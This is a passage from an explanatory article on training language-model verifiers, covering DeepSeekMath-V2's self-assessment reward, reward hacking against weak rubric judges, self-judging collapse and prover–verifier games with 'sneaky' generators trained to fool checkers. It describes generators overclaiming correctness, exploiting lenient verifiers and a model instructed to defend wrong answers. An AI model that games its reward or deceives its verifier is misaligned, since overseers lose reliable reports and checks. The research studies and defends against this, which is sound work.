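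4. They trained a generator to write proofs, with the verifier's score as its reward.
5. They then required the generator to assess each of its own proofs in the same format as the verifier, and rewarded it for the assessment too.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 after step 3, and its proof scores were no less accurate. But the meta-verifier rated that quality, and its ratings had also been part of the verifier's reward, so the rise partly reflects agreement between the two models.

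Step 5 was a response to a habit of the generator. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The new reward was

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m,

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and m is the quality of the generator's written assessment. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. The table shows the reward when the written assessment gets full marks.

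| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator claims 1 | Generator claims 0.5 | Generator claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

If a proof is worthless, the generator earns 0 for calling it perfect and up to 0.24 for admitting the fatal flaw. Inventing a flaw doesn't earn the full 0.24, because m falls if the assessment is wrong. Unlike a reward for acceptance, this reward also gives the generator no benefit for a false claim of success, because the generator's own score has no effect on s.

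The reward for admitting failure doesn't encourage the generator to give up, either. Suppose a proof has a probability p of being perfect and is otherwise worthless. Claiming a score of 0 earns 0.24 + 0.52p on average if the assessment gets full marks, so even a doubtful attempt is worth more than a deliberately worthless proof. Claiming a score of 1 earns p on average, which is better when p is above 0.5. The reward therefore encourages the generator to claim the more likely score, but not to report its exact confidence.

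All of this depends on the verifier's score. If the verifier mistakenly gives a flawed proof a score of 1, a generator that notices the flaw and reports a score of 0 gets a reward of at most 0.76, while one that calls the proof perfect can get 1. The reward is therefore for agreeing with the verifier, which encourages accurate self-assessment only as far as the experts' scores have made the verifier accurate.

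As the generator improved, its errors became harder for the verifier to find, so the verifier needed new labels. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues produced these automatically. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and further checks tested every flaw it reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof got that score. If no reported flaw held up, it got a score of 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. Spot checks showed that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

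The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the most promising proofs for up to 16 rounds. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real flaws in its proof. In another test, the model attempted each of a set of shortlisted Olympiad problems 32 times and picked the attempt it had scored highest. Those picks scored well above the average attempt, although the model's own verifier gave the marks in this test.

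### A label that neither role can move

Soft-SVeRL's labelled examples, the tests used by Singh and colleagues and the experts' scores behind DeepSeekMath-V2 all stay the same if the model relaxes its verdicts or writes answers that are easier to judge. DeepSeekMath-V2's labels are the least independent of the model, because the later ones come from a verifier that the experts had by then trained only indirectly.

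Such a check also has to be accurate. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generator on medical and scientific questions with a separate verifier whose weights stayed fixed. With GPT-4o-mini, a weak verifier, the reward kept rising while scores from a panel of three stronger models levelled off. Among the checklist items for which the generator had just started to get credit, the share that all three panel models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, that share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine, with no upward trend.

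A developer can't detect this problem from the training record alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a fixed verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. They compare two cases with the same verifier and training process, one where every accepted answer is right and one where some are wrong. The rewards and updates are identical, so the records are too, and no analysis of them can tell the cases apart. A method that uses only the record to reduce accepted errors therefore can't guarantee that it won't also reduce right answers. Audits that check whether some accepted answers are actually correct can distinguish the cases, and Moya and colleagues used them to reduce accepted errors and increase correct answers in a language model.

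### How far training gets without labels

Many researchers have tried to train models without labels by rewarding confidence or agreement among a model's own answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared such methods and found that they all sharpen the model's initial preferences. Accuracy rises at first if the model tends to be confident when it is right, but performance later collapses. The timing of the collapse depends mainly on the model's initial knowledge, not on the details of the method. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse.

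Rewarding a model according to its own verdicts can fail even without a more lenient verifier. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer school mathematics problems, judge its answers and train towards those it accepted. With step-by-step reasoning switched off to keep accuracy low, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. In one run, the information each verdict carried about correctness, calculated from the acceptance rates, fell from about 0.08 bits to less than 0.01.

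Much of the damage here came from changes in the answers. A frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written afterwards. Judges from other model families also accepted more wrong answers after training. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the true answer, acceptance did not rise in this way. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that is usually right can't have a large gap. With reasoning switched on and a starting accuracy of 84%, the gap was only about 9 points.

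*When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) also uses a frozen copy of the model to judge answers to questions about images. It doesn't use the judge's raw scores as the reward, because a few high scores could dominate training and pull the model towards the judge's preferences.

Zhou found that changing how the judge reaches its verdict was a better safeguard. The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. In a further experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the generator's answer, and the generator earned a reward only if their answers matched. The judge then accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the generator's accuracy hardly changed. The method also requires a judge that can solve the problems (this one could 93% of the time) and makes different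 mistakes from the generator. The medical models that Jin and colleagues tested usually repeated their errors when they answered again from scratch, so as judges they would often have approved their own wrong answers.

Training without human labels can do much better if a formal check decides the reward. In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a model answers a mathematics problem several times, and software tries to prove the most common answer correct in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If the proof succeeds, the attempts that gave that answer earn a reward. Otherwise, the method penalises that answer and spreads a small reward over the more popular alternatives. Models trained this way did about as well on first attempts as models trained on ground-truth answers. The model can't influence what counts as a valid proof, but the check also depends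 on a faithful translation of the problem into Lean.

*J-Zero* goes furthest without labels or formal proofs in the training loop. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a challenger to write hard tasks, a solver to answer them and a judge to score the answers. The judge learns from two kinds of comparison, never from its own scores. It learns to prefer the solver's answer to the challenger's, because only the solver has trained to answer well, and to prefer an answer assembled from solved subtasks to one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

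These rules are only roughly right. Claude Opus 4.8, as an outside judge, chose the solver's answer over the challenger's 88% of the time at first and about 66% later. It chose the assembled answer only 21% of the time in the first round, but between 70% and 80% in later rounds. The solver still improved for ten rounds. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 9.5 points on tasks with checkable answers and 11.2 points on open-ended tasks. With a frozen judge, it made about four-fifths of the gain on checkable tasks and three-fifths of the gain on open-ended ones, so training the judge mattered more for open-ended tasks.

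This is real progress without new labels, but the judge began as an existing reward model, trained on preference labels that people and AI systems had curated together. The judge and solver also had separate weights, so training the solver to earn more reward could not directly make the judge more lenient. Chu and colleagues leave the case of one model in all three roles to future work.

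## Can a verifier learn from a generator that is paid to fool it?

When the same reward trains a model as both generator and verifier, the verifier can become lenient and the generator can write answers to suit it. In prover–verifier games, developers instead reward the generator for misleading the verifier, so the verifier has to find signs of correctness that a wrong answer can't easily imitate.

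*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced these games for yes/no questions. The verifier is trustworthy but limited, and it is rewarded for giving the right answer. The generator, called a prover, is more capable, and its reward rises with the verifier's confidence in "yes", whatever the true answer is. Their incentives therefore agree when the true answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no".

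When the generator can send any message without penalty, this incentive leaves the messages with no usable information, but here the verifier can check the message against the question. In one of Anil and colleagues' tasks, an image is a grid of red and blue squares containing one plus sign, and the question is whether the plus is blue. The verifier can look at only part of the image, and the generator tells it where to look. After training, the generator sent the location of the plus if it was blue. Otherwise it sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier looked there and answered "no".

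If blue pluses and decoys are equally likely at every location, the location alone carries zero bits about the colour. The location and what the verifier finds there together determine the colour, which provides one bit of information when the two colours are equally common. As with proofs in disclosure theory, the generator supplies evidence but can't make a false case pass the check.

A verifier that works in this way has two properties, whose names come from the theory of interactive proofs in computer science:

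- **Completeness.** If the true answer is "yes", some generator can always convince the verifier of it.
- **Soundness.** If the true answer is "no", no generator can convince the verifier of "yes".

### Why the order of moves matters

"Moving first" means fixing a rule for handling questions before the other player does. Whichever player moves first in this sense, the generator still sends its message before the verifier gives its verdict. The player who commits first is the leader, and the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader chooses its rule anticipating that the follower's rule will be a best response to it.

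Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits first and in when the players see the question.

| Order | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits before generator, and before seeing the question (two versions) | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both commit together, then see the question | Yes | No | The verifier may ignore the generator |
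| Generator commits, then verifier, then both see the question | No | No | The generator hides everything |
| Verifier sees the question before committing (four versions) | No | No | The verifier adopts a fixed answer |

In the bottom row, the rule is chosen for one known question, so it can be "say yes" or "say no", whichever is right. The verifier can then avoid mistakes without learning anything about how to check answers.

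When the generator commits first, it does best by sending messages that carry no information about the correct answer. Suppose that half of the true answers are "yes", that the verifier has only the message to go on, and that the generator's loss is −log₂ of the probability the verifier gives to "yes". If the generator commits to messages that reveal the answer, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0 whenever the answer is "no", and the generator's loss on those questions is infinite. If it commits to the same message every time, the verifier does best by giving "yes" a probability of one half, and the generator's loss is 1 on every question. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone". The failure depends on the logarithm in the loss, because a generator that maximized the average probability of "yes" would get one half either way.

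When the players commit at the same time, a complete and sound protocol and pooling are both Nash equilibria. The verifier can avoid pooling by committing first. If it adopts a complete and sound rule, the generator's best response is to supply valid evidence whenever it exists, and the verifier makes no errors. The verifier never prefers a rule that isn't complete and sound, because any such rule leads to some errors.

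Finding such an equilibrium directly takes a lot of computation. Anil and colleagues instead searched for a Nash equilibrium by training the two players in turns, then tested whether the resulting verifier was sound.

### A test for private codes

A verifier can reach high accuracy in training without checking anything. It may have learned to rely on an irrelevant feature of the generator's messages that happens to correlate with the right answer. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and attacked it, either by training the generator further or by optimising the messages directly.

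Verifiers trained in the game and verifiers trained alongside a fully cooperative generator both accepted every true "yes". Under attack, the verifiers from the game still rejected at least 99% of the "no" cases, while the others rejected none. (The tables label this rejection rate "precision", but the captions also call it "specificity", and precision can't be zero when a verifier accepts every true "yes".) These were toy tasks, and the results for the image task come from the best of four runs.

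The cooperative pair effectively shared a private code. If the generator always sends message 5 for "yes" and message 9 for "no", the message carries a full bit and the verifier is always right. But only this convention connects message 5 to the question, so a generator with a different objective can send it every time. The consensus game's equilibria have the same weakness.

Training against an opposed generator can remove such codes. Suppose that every right solution to a maths problem has a tidy layout, as do one in ten wrong solutions, and that right and wrong solutions are equally common. The layout then carries about 0.76 bits of information about correctness, and a verifier will learn to rely on it. A generator that is rewarded for convincing wrong solutions will copy the layout, and once all its wrong solutions have it, the layout carries no information. The verifier then has to use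 features that are harder to fake, such as whether each step follows from the one before. This training only removes features that the generator learns to fake, so a verifier that the generator can no longer fool may still have weaknesses.

### Helpful and sneaky generators

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, adapts the game to language models. The generator writes worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and the verifier judges each solution instead of answering the question. A prompt gives the generator one of two roles at random. The helpful role is to write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and the sneaky role is to write an incorrect solution that convinces it.

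Let h(x) and s(x) be the helpful and sneaky solutions to problem x. Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, from 0 to 1, and let c be 1 if the solution's final answer matches the ground-truth answer and 0 if it doesn't. The verifier's reward is

R_V = −½ E[ℓ(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] − ½ E[ℓ(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))],

where E is the average over problems and ℓ is a loss that is zero only when the score equals c. The generator's reward is

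R_G = ½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x)))].

The function r must meet two conditions. A solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, a higher score from the verifier earns more. A simple choice is to pay v for a solution that fits and −1 for one that doesn't:

| | Right solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful generator earns | v | −1 |
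| Sneaky generator earns | −1 | v |
| Verifier does best with | v = 1 | v = 0 |

Filling in any row of this table requires knowing which column a solution belongs in, so the helpful, sneaky and verifier rewards all depend on the ground-truth label. The sneaky role makes better use of these labels, but training still requires them.

### What the theorem proves

In this version, completeness means that the helpful generator's solutions are always right and score 1. Soundness means that any wrong solution a generator of the same class could write scores 0. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an arrangement is an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first if and only if it has both properties.

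One direction of the proof is short. If both properties hold, the verifier has no loss to reduce and the helpful generator already has the maximum score. The sneaky generator can't improve either, because it scores 0 with any wrong solution and would score lower with a right one.

For the other direction, start from an equilibrium in which the verifier has zero loss.

1. If the helpful generator gave a wrong solution to some problem, it could earn more by switching to a right one. So its solutions must all be right, and zero loss means they all score 1.
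2. If some wrong solution scored above 0, the sneaky generator would do best to submit it or one that scored even higher. The verifier would then have a loss, which contradicts the starting point. So every wrong solution scores 0.

The argument needs a generator that can produce any solution. Kirchner and colleagues assume that the generators can be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions, but they acknowledge that language models don't fit this description. A language model samples its output at random and can write only some of the possible solutions. If it never produces a wrong solution that would fool the verifier, the rewards don't reveal the verifier's flaw, and the flaw remains.

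Zero loss also requires that the available verifiers include a perfect judge, which is a demanding condition for a small model. The theorem for the game of Anil and colleagues restricts the generator to deterministic rules and the verifier to mixtures of such rules. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) prove that without these restrictions, a verifier-first equilibrium can lack a valid protocol and a valid protocol can fail to be an equilibrium. They propose exchanges with several rounds of questions, which in theory let a limited verifier check a much wider class of problems than a single message does.

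### Training in rounds

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the generator's pretraining compute. Each round had two phases:

1. The researchers trained a fresh verifier to rank right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples came from the original generator and from the generators of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
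2. They then trained a fresh generator by reinforcement learning against that verifier, on a separate half of the problems.

Wrong solutions that fooled one verifier thus became training data for the next. Over the rounds, the sneaky generator needed more and more training steps to find wrong solutions that scored as well as right ones. Its errors also became subtler, confined to a small part of a mostly sound solution.

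To check that this wasn't a side effect of using one model for both roles, the researchers attacked the verifiers with separately trained sneaky models. Those attacks also took longer in later rounds. After the initial round, a verifier with a hundredth of the generator's compute withstood all three kinds of attack for the full 8,000 steps the researchers ran them. A verifier with a thousandth of the generator's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three until round 4.

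The reward that worked best violates the theorem's conditions. It compares each solution's score with the average score for the same problem. If a solution scores above average, its reward is the difference when it fits the role and the negative of that difference when it doesn't. Every below-average solution receives −1. A convincing solution that doesn't fit the role can therefore receive a higher reward than an unconvincing one that does.

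A reward that kept to the conditions trained less well, probably because the helpful and sneaky roles drifted into different styles, which let a verifier tell who had written a solution without checking the mathematics. A generator rewarded for fooling the verifier is a useful test only while its wrong solutions look like right ones. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to guess the role. Under the reward that trained better, this model could separate the roles almost perfectly by the end of the first round but was close to chance throughout the last. Under the reward that kept to the conditions, the roles stayed easy to tell apart.

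The verifier's size relative to the generator also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than in the main experiment. When the verifier was as large as the generator, which is the setting closest to a model checking its own answers, it did not become more robust in later rounds, and the generator's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a generator can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings.

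### The cost of legibility

The aim of the 2024 study was legibility, meaning solutions that a person or a weaker model can check. But when the generator was trained only for right answers, its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still right.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) collected almost 16,000 judgements from 75 contractors, who had up to 45 seconds for each solution. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on less optimised ones. With the helpful generator, they became faster and more accurate over the rounds, and by the end its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's. The study left out problems that a generator always got right or always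 got wrong, about a third of the total in each round.

People also seemed to find sneaky solutions from later rounds harder to catch. That result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the earlier rounds first, so tiredness or practice may have affected it.

The helpful generator's solutions were legible but less accurate than those of a generator trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Its accuracy improved half as much, reaching about 60% compared with about 80%.

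They also tried dropping the roles and rewarding the generator only for the verifier's score, so labels were used only to train the verifier. The verifiers still became somewhat harder to exploit from round to round, but people's accuracy in the same flawed pilot did not change significantly.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

Part of the legibility tax may arise because the generator had to work out the answer and explain it in the same solution. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using a separate model for each task, and Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver only for correct answers and then froze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solutions so that a small verifier can check them.

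The translator has two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it sees the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. Kim and Lee prove that the verifier-first equilibria are exactly those in which the faithful translator keeps every answer and the verifier is complete and sound. Their looser definition of completeness requires the verifier to accept the right solutions but allows the solver to get some problems wrong. Their proof also assumes that the verifier has access to a perfect judge.

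The method still requires labels to train the solver and the verifier and to give the sneaky translator the true answer. In practice, labels also affect the faithful role, where an above-average score earns a reward if the solver was right and a penalty if it was wrong.

The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7b, and the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

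| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Older method, one generator for both jobs | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. This follows from the design, because the prompt includes the solver's final answer and the reward penalises any change to it. Kim and Lee did not test with people whether the translations are easier to check. They report that translations became shorter and better organised over eight rounds. But in the example they print, the last version works out that a library lent 42 books one day and 126 the next, then gives the total as 168 without showing the addition.

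The 22.3% should also be treated with caution because it comes from Kim and Lee's reconstruction of the 2024 method, which used different models, prompts and training algorithms and was stopped after four rounds. The gap of 35 points is much wider than the 20 points in the original study. Kim and Lee suggest that the generator in the older method may have been hampered by having no room to reason before writing its proof, as well as by having to do both jobs at once.

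### A critic that may be lying

*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) moved the helpful and sneaky roles to critics. A model attempts a mathematics problem. If its solution is wrong, a helpful critic points to the mistake without correcting it, and if the solution is right, a misleading critic invents a mistake. The model then has to decide whether to revise without knowing which critic it is facing.

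A critic objects every time, so the objection carries no information about whether the solution is right. The model can learn something about that only by checking the critic's claims. Ground-truth answers determine which critic appears and are used to compute all three rewards. The model gets a reward for ending with the right answer, and a larger one if it was right from the start. The helpful critic is rewarded when the model changes a wrong answer to a right one, and the misleading critic is rewarded when the model changes a right answer to a wrong one.

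The gains were small. On a set of 500 competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 49.4% to 49.0% after one round, then rose to 51.7% after two. Wang and colleagues attribute the later rise to stronger attacks from the misleading critic. A smaller Qwen model's score rose from 55.4% to 57.6% in the first round but fell to 56.1% in the second.

Newer models can resist some deception without such training. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to 198 hard science questions to a smaller verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't told about the deception. The verifier accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers, and 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was smaller and that it should keep up a convincing defence. A verifier that rejected every answer would do even better on this test, so these rates alone don't show that Haiku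 can tell right answers from wrong ones. Sonnet was also only instructed to deceive, whereas the sneaky generators of 2024 had trained for thousands of steps against the verifier they were trying to fool.
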